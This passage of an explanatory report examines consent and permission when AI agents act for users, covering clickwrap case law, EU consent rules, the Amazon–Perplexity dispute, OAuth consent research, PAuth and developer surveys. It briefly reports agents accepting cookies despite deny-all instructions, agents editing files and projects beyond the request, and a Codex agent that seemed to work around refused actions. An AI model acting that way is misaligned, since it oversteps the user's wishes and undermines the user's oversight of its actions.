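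Two of the three judges held that she had not agreed. They refused to combine the clear wording of the first screen with the better placement of the other two, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented. He counted three conspicuous notices and three clicks, and warned that the decision would force companies to change screens that the court had approved.

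The dissent has a point about consistency, since "signing up" and "Continue" differ hardly more than "creating an account" and "Register", which the Second Circuit had accepted. But the majority's requirement is easy to meet and sensible to adopt for permission prompts. It calls for text next to the button that identifies the button and states what pressing it will do.

### Where the "wraps" fall

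Lawyers classify online agreements by the action that supposedly counts as acceptance. In clickwrap, the user accepts by clicking a button or box that says they agree. The other labels are variations on clickwrap, and *Chabolla* ranks them roughly as follows.

| Type | What the user does | Usual result in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Keeps using a site that has terms behind a link | Courts consistently decline to enforce it |
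| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or buys, near a notice that doing so accepts linked terms | Depends on layout and wording |
| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button to agree | Courts routinely enforce it |
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through all the terms before being able to click | Courts usually enforce it, as the strongest form of notice |

*Specht* is close to a browsewrap case, and the other three cases roughly involve sign-in wraps. A post on Eric Goldman's internet-law blog, *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), argues that courts should abandon all of these categories. They mattered little in *Chabolla*, where the judges examined the font, the spacing and the words on each button.

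The kind of purchase also matters, because someone opening an account is more likely to expect a continuing relationship, and therefore terms, than someone buying one item. According to the law firm Proskauer, a California federal court in *Cody v. Jill Acquisition* (June 2025) declined to enforce terms shown below a "Place Order" button because the customer had checked out as a guest. Other courts had enforced terms presented in similar layouts against registered customers. The Lisbon user, buying one flight and one hotel stay, may be closer to the guest.

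Appeals courts have not settled on how strict to be about online agreements. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit followed *Chabolla*'s reasoning in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, though one judge wanted the court to rethink its approach, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2025) contrasts both decisions with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the Fourth Circuit enforced a streaming service's terms.

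Rulings from 2026 are just as mixed. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, reports that in *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, a dispute over unredeemable credits, a district judge reached the opposite result from *Chabolla*, in ClassPass's favor. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, decided in February, an Indiana federal court enforced clickwrap terms on the screen of a cryptocurrency kiosk against a customer who was the victim of a scam. Faden and Beauchamp would probably deny that someone whom a fraudster is manipulating has autonomously authorized the payment, but the click was enough to send the customer's claim against the kiosk's operator to arbitration.

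### Where Europe prescribes the gesture

European data-protection law leaves much less to inference. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent.

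The EU's Court of Justice applied that standard in *Planet49* (2019). A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had two boxes. Entrants had to tick the first, which allowed marketing by sponsors. The second, which allowed tracking cookies, was already ticked. The court held that leaving it ticked was not consent, because no one can tell whether a person who did so agreed to cookies or never noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the cookies either, because consent has to be specific to what it permits.

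A separate rule protects people who order online. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an order button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If it doesn't, the order does not bind the consumer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a customer had reserved four hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled, in German, "complete booking". He did not turn up and was billed more than €2,000 for the cancellation. The Court of Justice held that judges may look only at the words on the button, even if the rest of the page makes the obligation to pay clear. It left the German court to decide whether "booking" necessarily implies payment in everyday German. In *Conny* (2024), the Court of Justice extended the button rule to payments that fall due only if a further condition is met.

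The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a case very like the Lisbon user's $45 insurance. In *ebookers.com* (2012), a travel site added flight-cancellation insurance to bookings by default, and customers who didn't want it had to opt out. The court held that such extras require an opt-in, even when a separate insurer provides them.

The two approaches differ because they protect different things. Both sides of a contract plan around it. An airline, for example, holds a seat and stops offering it to other people. American courts therefore protect reliance on a reasonable appearance of agreement, and they judge each screen after the fact, without a "bright-line test" for design (*Chabolla*). Consent to tracking involves much less reliance. The company that wants the data also designs the screen, and it gains when people overlook the choice. If the law inferred consent whenever that was plausible,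 it would reward confusing screens. The GDPR instead fixes in advance the kind of act that counts and makes the company show that it took place. The order button applies a similar idea when a consumer takes on a debt.

The contrast between European and American law has limits, because national contract law in Europe still infers agreement from conduct in many situations, and *Berman* came close to prescribing the wording American websites should use. A person can also perform a prescribed gesture without understanding what they are agreeing to.

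### When the agent clicks

Nearly all of these cases assume a person at the screen. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act partly addresses what happens when software acts instead. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for U.S. states, approved the Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages or performances, without an individual reviewing or acting on each one. Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract.

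So nobody escapes a contract merely because software made the final click. The drafters' comments explain that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The drafters mainly had in mind programs with preset instructions, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and expected courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". The federal E-SIGN Act likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Whether an agent exceeded its instructions is a separate question of authority, governed by agency law.

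The uniform Act also lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, they must promptly notify the other side that they did not intend to be bound and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They must also not have benefited from what they received. The parties can't contract out of this protection.

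The rule was written for cases where a person makes the error and the form has no review page, as when the Lisbon user personally types 11 nights instead of 1 into the hotel's booking form. It works badly when the user's own agent buys the $45 insurance. The airline can argue that the rule doesn't apply because the agent made the error, not an individual. A review page at checkout would also help the airline, even though only the agent saw it. The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake or argue that the agent had no authority to buy.

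Even if the agent's click can form a contract, lawyers still have to decide which act was the user's assent to the terms. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) describes this as a choice between the user's earlier configuration and the agent's later click, but also lists chat confirmations, requests between computers and payment approvals as candidates.

There is a good case for treating the set-up as the user's agreement, because it may be the only thing a human did. This also fits the drafters' comment about intention. But a user who sets up an agent on Monday hasn't chosen the airline it will find on Thursday, let alone read that airline's refund policy. The agent's click happens where the price and terms are displayed, but the user who would be bound by them isn't there. Patel thinks this absence could strengthen a claim of procedural unconscionability, a doctrine under which courts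 can refuse to enforce terms that someone had no fair opportunity to consider. Companies usually reply that the customer could have read the terms, but that argument is much weaker when only software went through the checkout.

Patel expects courts to apply existing doctrine to agents and advises companies to choose one event as the act of assent, then design around it. That would help with record-keeping, but one event probably can't show agreement to the whole contract. The request for a room in Lisbon is decent evidence that the user wanted to enter some contract with a hotel. The agent's click identifies which hotel and on what terms. Neither is good evidence that the user agreed to a term they had no reason to expect. In one of Patel's examples, a shopping agent buys an equivalent replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The more freedom the agent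 had to choose the product, the harder it is to say that the user agreed to the terms attached to it.

The two-part test also gives odd results when an agent does the clicking. A model that reads a page's underlying text can read a notice in tiny grey type as easily as any other text, so the screens in *Berman* might give an agent adequate notice while giving its user none. The company can reasonably infer that a person clicked if the agent looks like an ordinary browser, but if the agent identifies itself, the company knows that perhaps nobody read the page. Disclosure by agents could therefore weaken a company's claim that its customers agreed, at least to surprising terms, unless courts treat what an agent reads as notice to its user.

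### Cookie banners that nobody saw

Agents already make clicks of this kind on cookie banners. Saito and colleagues tested agents on mock websites, varying the design of the consent dialog and the instructions. The agents tended to accept, which was the easiest way past the dialog. When explicitly told to deny everything, they still accepted in 14.4% of the trials in which they interacted with the dialog, and that rate varied with both the instructions and the design. This shows that an instruction to refuse is an unreliable safeguard, but because the sites were mock-ups, the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents accept cookies on the open web.

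The problem in *Planet49* arises here even if every box starts empty. The site records an affirmative click, as European law requires, but the click may indicate nothing about the wishes of the person being tracked. If that person gave a deny-all instruction, the click contradicts the only wish they expressed. The site usually cannot tell whether a click reflects the person's wishes.

The way a user sets up an agent might sometimes provide valid consent. The GDPR's preamble lists choosing technical settings as a possible affirmative act, so a person could perhaps tell an agent to accept a clearly described kind of cookie from particular sites. A general request to find a hotel is far too vague to count. The GDPR doesn't require consent for an agent to decline tracking, however. An agent that refuses by default, and leaves the banner to the user when it cannot refuse, would avoid signaling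 consent that the user never gave.

### Whose visit is it?

Sometimes a website's owner does not want the agent there. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have identified the Assistant as an agent and let Amazon block it, and the two companies fought over that choice. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and its California counterpart.

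On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal was decisive, whether or not customers had let the Assistant in. The decision relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the Ninth Circuit in that case let a platform revoke a third party's access even though users had given the third party their credentials. On that reasoning, a user's permission cannot replace the website's.

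The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. It asked instead who had accessed Amazon's computers, and began with how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. Comet runs on the user's machine, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers.

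Amazon argued that Perplexity was still using the Assistant to get in. The court disagreed, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes its reasoning: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and the court held that the user gains access here, with the Assistant's help. Because the same words define a crime, the judges also resolved any ambiguity against liability. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of the customers who had switched the Assistant on.

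The ruling is only a narrow victory for user permission. The court held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, so, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, it never decided whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. It did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a website's objection, and it expressly left open tort claims and other settings. The court was also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Amazon's claims continue in the district court.

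The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. Cooley sees more legal risk for agents that do not work through the user's own computer. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser when Michael and Roesner tested it, so the same user request might have a different legal result there than on the user's own machine. That is an odd basis for deciding what a person has permitted, since most users don't know which machine is loading the page.

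Treating the visit as the user's also moves some of the risk to the user. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to customers who use or enable one. Perplexity may therefore avoid liability under the CFAA while its customer is in breach of contract. Ordinary contract law would then determine whether those conditions bind a particular customer, based partly on the layout of the screen where the customer supposedly agreed. Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, worries that more websites will now add contractual restrictions that people breach without knowing it.

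A user's permission also doesn't oblige the website to cooperate. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity. Eleven days later, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon had also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence about its own servers. The August ruling rests on a description of how the Assistant works, so new evidence about those servers could reopen the question of who was accessing Amazon's site.

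## What do people take in when they press "Allow"?

Courts ask what a reasonable user would have noticed on a screen, while researchers have measured what actual users notice, mostly on the screens where people give an application access to a phone or an online account. Agents often get access to email and calendars through the same kind of screen.

### From request to revocation

Suppose the Lisbon user connects a Gmail account so that the agent can look up an old booking. The agent's application sends the user's browser to Google with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading email or adding calendar events. Google turns the list into a consent screen. If the user approves, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to later requests. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond OAuth* that whoever holds such a token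 can usually use it, and that the service can't tell one permitted use from another.

| Step | What the user sees | What the application can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A "Connect" button, then a Google page | Nothing yet |
| Consent screen | The application's name and a description of the access it wants | Nothing until the user approves |
| Token | The application again, now connected | Anything within the scopes, any number of times |
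| Expiry | Usually nothing | Get a new access token without the user, if it holds a refresh token |
| Revocation | A settings page, if the user goes looking for it | Nothing further in that account |

An access token's expiry mainly limits how long the token is useful if stolen. The user's approval can last for as long as the application can renew the token, so expiry could be mistaken for a limit on the permission.

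The scopes can also allow much more than the task requires. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) recorded one permission to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". If the Lisbon user grants that permission so the agent can find one booking, the agent can also delete every email. Google announced more granular choices in 2018, but in September 2021 Balash and colleagues found that popular services, including Dropbox and Zoom, still made users accept all the requested permissions or none.

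Even the developer may not get to choose which permissions an app receives. Robinson and Bonneau (2014), in *Cognitive Disconnect*, examined 177 websites that let people sign in with Facebook, and built their own test site. They compared the permissions a site requested with those Facebook granted and those it showed the user. If a site requested any one of eight "write" permissions, such as creating notes, Facebook granted all eight, including uploading photos and updating the user's status. The user saw only one line, usually a version of "post to Facebook for you". Robinson and Bonneau reported this as a security bug. Facebook replied that the behavior was deliberate and made things simpler for developers and users.

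### Noticing and understanding

Until Android introduced permission requests while an app was running, it showed the full list before installation, and the user could accept all of it or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 Android users install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about permissions. They excluded one person who had never installed an app unaided. Of the other 24, four looked at the list, ten didn't look but knew it was there, and ten didn't know it existed.

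Felt and colleagues also asked each person in the online group three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right. That figure overstates their confusion, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one right option. The screen's design also caused some of the mistakes. Android put the permission to place phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and while 35% of people knew that it allowed calls, 32% thought it allowed charges to their credit card.

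The list did help a minority. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

Robinson and Bonneau's survey suggests that the wording matters a lot. They recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each a real Facebook message with the website's name changed. Half saw a message that separately listed the items the site could read, and the other half saw the one-line message about posting. Everyone then ticked what they thought the site could do. On average, people correctly identified a read permission 80% of the time and a write permission 26% of the time. Only 9% realized the site could add or modify their photos.

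This is decent evidence for specific wording, but it isn't conclusive because reading and posting may differ in other ways that affect how well people understand them. The survey probably also overstates everyone's understanding, since people answering questions about a dialog read it more carefully than people who just want to log in.

When the wording was vague, people seem to have guessed what it meant from what they knew about the website. In a second survey of 300 people, 22% thought that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, would be able to add and modify photos, compared with 5% for an anonymous messaging site called iFlikeU. The two messages differed only in the site's name and description, and they granted the same permissions.

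People also misjudged how a new permission interacted with limits they had already set. Robinson and Bonneau asked another 100 people which photo albums the image-sharing site Imgur could see if they approved its request. Most didn't realize that it could see all of them, including albums the user had marked as visible to nobody else. A user who has restricted who can see a calendar could make the same mistake when connecting an agent to it.

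Clear wording can't help people who don't read it. *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* reports a laboratory experiment on the same Facebook login. Neither the layout of the dialog nor the amount of data requested had any observable effect on what participants did, probably because they didn't read the dialogs. Yet 88% broadly understood what data the site would collect, and 15% refused to use the login on privacy grounds. This is probably because they already knew how Facebook login worked.

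So a user who ignores the screen can still understand what they are allowing, but only if they learned it elsewhere. By the time of that experiment, people had seen plenty of Facebook logins. Far fewer people have that kind of experience with an agent that can read and send their email.

### Access that continues out of sight

Felt and the Facebook researchers studied the moment of approval. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied how apps used permissions afterwards. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week and logged every time an app used something that required permission. The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app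 used GPS, but apps mostly found the phone's location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used something sensitive, such as their location or text messages, and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the group would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests it judged. The most common reason was that the request had nothing to do with what the app was for. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

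The 35% figure may be too high, because refusing is easy in a survey, where nothing stops working. But the participants were judging apps they had chosen to install and use. Their objections show that a general "yes" can cover a lot that the person would have refused if asked specifically. Asking every time would have been impractical, because apps checked the most sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds per user.

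Online accounts have a similar problem over a longer period. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users, 214 of whom then installed a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their Google account. The apps had held access for 285 days on average, with a median of 142 days and a maximum of nearly seven years.

Of the 143 people who had connected at least one app, a third could not remember authorizing one of the apps the researchers asked about, and 49% had not known that at least one of them could access their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. In the first survey, 95 people said they had not connected any apps or weren't sure, but 52 of them had.

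Surprisingly, participants also worried more about apps seeing personal information, such as their email address, than about apps that could change their calendar, contacts or stored files. Balash and colleagues suspect that people were extending their trust in Google to the apps. One participant reasoned, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," but in such cases Google had only provided the login and the consent screen.

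About four in five of the people with connected apps rarely or never reviewed them, but after seeing the list, 95% of participants wanted a reminder to review them at least once a year. People were also far more likely to want to keep an app they had used recently. Balash and colleagues therefore suggest that Google could revoke access automatically after a period of disuse, or require fresh approval every year. That seems sensible for agents too, though it would do little to limit an agent that someone uses daily for one purpose but whose token allows it to do much more.

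### Why an agent is harder to predict

The percentages in these studies describe particular screens, most of which have since changed. The difficulty they reveal is worse with agents, because people relied on guesses about what an app would do. Someone who knows that Flickr stores photos can reasonably guess why it requests access to them. It is much harder to guess why an agent requests access when it books travel in the morning and sorts invoices in the afternoon.

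Wu and colleagues explain why neither of the usual times to ask for permission works well for agents. Asking at installation works only if the developer already knows what the app will need, but an agent works that out during the task, partly from instructions in other software. A badly designed travel tool, for example, might include an instruction to supply a passport number for a domestic flight. Asking at the moment of use works on phones because an app needs only a handful of things, whereas an agent may need many pieces of data to answer one request. They think asking up front could still suit the narrower job of connecting an account through OAuth.

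In one study, 205 people trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it should share in a range of situations. They often permitted too much or too little, as people had with earlier systems. There is still little research on consent screens built specifically for agents. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared ConLeash, a new system for approving MCP tool calls, with a baseline, but only 16 people took part.

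OAuth is also poorly suited to agents that work for a group. In an example from *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a company's chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. OAuth was designed for software acting for one person, and it has no standard way to limit the agent to what all the members are allowed to see. When pressing "Allow", the officer may have understood what data the agent could read but overlooked who would read its answers.

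### Permission down to the payee and the amount

Sharma and colleagues think that narrower scopes can't solve the problem. A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need endless scopes to cover every combination of payee and amount. Some amounts also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. Their PAuth system instead treats the typed task as the permission, and each service works out which calls to expect.

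One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account, if the balance is over $1,000. Under OAuth, Chase could only ask whether the agent may make transfers. PAuth works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a model translates the text into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts the call that this bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a "slice". Chase's slice is a transfer to the user's Citi account of the balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
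3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, does the division itself and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone called John, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The user's answer doesn't authorize the agent to make another payment next month.

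Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, travel, shopping, office work and the messaging service Slack. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or payee, using a tool that the task didn't need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. When the tasks spelled everything out, all 100 ran without any questions to the user. Forty-four of them involved at least three tool calls, so a user approving each call would have had to click repeatedly, often to approve intermediate figures they had never seen.

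The researchers had to rewrite some tasks to get that result. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left something open or pointed to information elsewhere. One asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount, and another asked it to add a colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels. PAuth rightly sends such cases back to the user, but real requests probably resemble the original wording more than the rewrites.

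PAuth can handle an instruction to buy the cheapest item under $80, because the shop's prices determine which item that is. The Lisbon request, "Book my flight and hotel in Lisbon, up to $900", leaves the choice of hotel to the agent, so the user would probably have to approve the booking. The airline would also ask about the $45 insurance. These questions are still a large improvement on a general permission to spend money, because the user would be approving a specific purchase at a specific price each time.

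PAuth also depends on the user more than its test results suggest, because it assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. This is easy when the task is a sentence the user has just typed. But to avoid questions later, the agent can first rewrite the task, for example by replacing "the third address in my contacts file" with an actual email address. It highlights the change, and the user confirms the new text. If the user approves a wrong address without checking it, the signed task contains the error, and the email service will treat a message to that address as authorized. Users need to pay attention earlier and less often, but PAuth can't ensure that they read what they approve.

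The system also reduces privacy, because every service that checks the task has to see its text. The Lisbon hotel, for example, would learn that the user was willing to spend up to $900. Services would also have to install the system, or an organization would have to run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks tasks for them.

### How people who use agents at work decide

Software developers have more practice than most people at giving agents permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers, and the results are self-reported.

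In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour. The interviews suggest that much of this confidence concerns what the agent produces. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or said they had none. Several could follow the changes an agent made but didn't know how it chose its actions, when it would ask for permission or what happened to their data. To work out what an agent had done, 74% of survey respondents reviewed its changes themselves and 67% checked its logs or displayed reasoning. And 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

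Reviewing actions afterwards is a workable way to understand an agent that edits code, because a developer can usually inspect a change and undo it. It's much less useful for an agent that sends emails or books non-refundable hotel rooms, because by then it's too late to undo them.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Many looked for particular clues, such as the name of the file (32%) or the command or title (25%). Felt and colleagues found lower rates of attention among Android users, but the comparison is unreliable because they asked about one recent installation and checked the answer against observed behaviour, while Salerno and colleagues asked people about their general habits.

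Their decisions depended heavily on what the agent wanted to do:

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98% |
| Agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67% |
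| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 62% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 59% |
| Administrator ("root") access | Would never grant | 56% |

Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, yet most would never let an agent into their email. A label such as "read" is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will mind, because people see reading source code very differently from reading private messages. People also cared whether they could reverse an action. One interviewee, who was wary of letting an agent delete anything, relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in the permission prompt whether and how they can undo the action.

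The developers also described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the request. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README without being asked. In both cases, the software had correctly recorded what the agent was able to do but had no separate record of what the user wanted done, which is the gap PAuth tries to fill.

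Refusals were also ambiguous. One developer turned down several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the developer felt that it had got around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, which is often what a user would want. The developer couldn't tell, because "Deny" had applied only to the individual actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent to open a password file, or to attempt anything that requires the password.

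## Does asking more often make an approval mean more?

If people don't read a broad consent screen, an obvious alternative is to ask them about each action as it comes up, such as a single charge, file or message. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. But a busy user answers dozens of these questions a day, and people tend to look less closely at a dialog each time they see it.

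### Habit and choice

Habituation is a decrease in response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it, then unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning matches, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. The model fades when the warnings stop for a while, so attention partly recovers.

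Habituation to warnings can begin almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual-processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

People also skip dialogs for good reasons. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* argues that "Accept" and "Don't Accept" aren't a real choice when declining means the software won't load, so there is little point in reading. False alarms are another reason. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites a finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false security warnings because their owners had misconfigured them. It can be rational to click through those warnings, or to approve every command an agent runs in a disposable test folder.

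A developer who does that has made a decision about a whole class of actions, which could be a real authorization on Faden and Beauchamp's account. A habituated user hasn't decided anything about the command on the screen, although both clicks look the same in a log.

One way to tell whether people ignore a warning out of habit or by choice is to change how it looks without changing what it says or how risky the action is. Someone who has deliberately decided to ignore the warning has no reason to reconsider because its background turned red. If people start paying attention again, habituation was probably part of the problem.

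### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues used this method in two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour a day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied in color, symbol or animation, each four times a day. The average number of points on which their eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the varied warnings.

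In the second experiment, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

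At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden requests. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average, so even infrequent prompts can cause a large decline.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the group with changing designs remained much more careful. That is a good reason to attribute the gap between the groups to habituation. But the more careful group also declined by 11 points, which could reflect habituation, a lesson from experience or boredom with the task.

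More than a third of the permission screens in this experiment contained a forbidden request. Dangerous requests are probably much rarer in everyday work with an agent, which gives users less reason to keep checking the screens.

People can also bring habits from one dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that license agreements had trained people to click through anything similar. Users may therefore already be in the habit of pressing "Allow" when an agent first asks for permission.

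### Warnings that people heed

Akhawe and Felt found, however, that people do not ignore every security dialog. They analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
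| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two warnings were nearly always right, and people usually turned back. The identity warning often resulted from a harmless mistake by the site's owner, and people ignored it more often. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common identity error 82% of the time, and did so faster than for expired certificates, which were about a third as common and had a rate of 57%. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though people may also find an expired certificate on a familiar site more surprising.

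Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often they showed warnings. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. That person would click through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same decisions in both. Similarly, an agent product that keeps asking about a command the user has already approved will record a higher approval rate.

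Requiring an extra click didn't seem to make browser users reconsider. Chrome's warnings about malicious and fake sites took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users dismissed the warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as many times as needed. They hadn't designed their study to test this, and the two browsers' users may have differed in other ways.

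### Cookie banners

European websites have repeatedly asked people to consent to cookies for years, and the answers depend heavily on the banner's layout. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized the banners people saw. Without any manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options were behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly towards whatever was easier to reach. In a smaller experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

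Extra clicks seem to matter for cookie banners but not for browser warnings. This is probably because someone who sees a browser warning wants to reach a particular page, and will click twice if they have decided to ignore the risk. Someone who sees a cookie banner mostly wants it to go away, and either answer will do that. Many permission prompts are like cookie banners, because the user wants the agent to get on with the work and "Allow" is the quickest way to make that happen.

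The European Commission wants websites to ask less often. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would stop a site from asking again for six months after a refusal, and would let people set their preferences once in the browser for sites to follow. It was still a proposal in 2026, and lawmakers were weighing relief from constant banners against the loss of a decision at each site. A browser preference is a standing rule, so the plan would replace many approvals that mean little with one choice that people might make more carefully.

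### What Claude Code users approve

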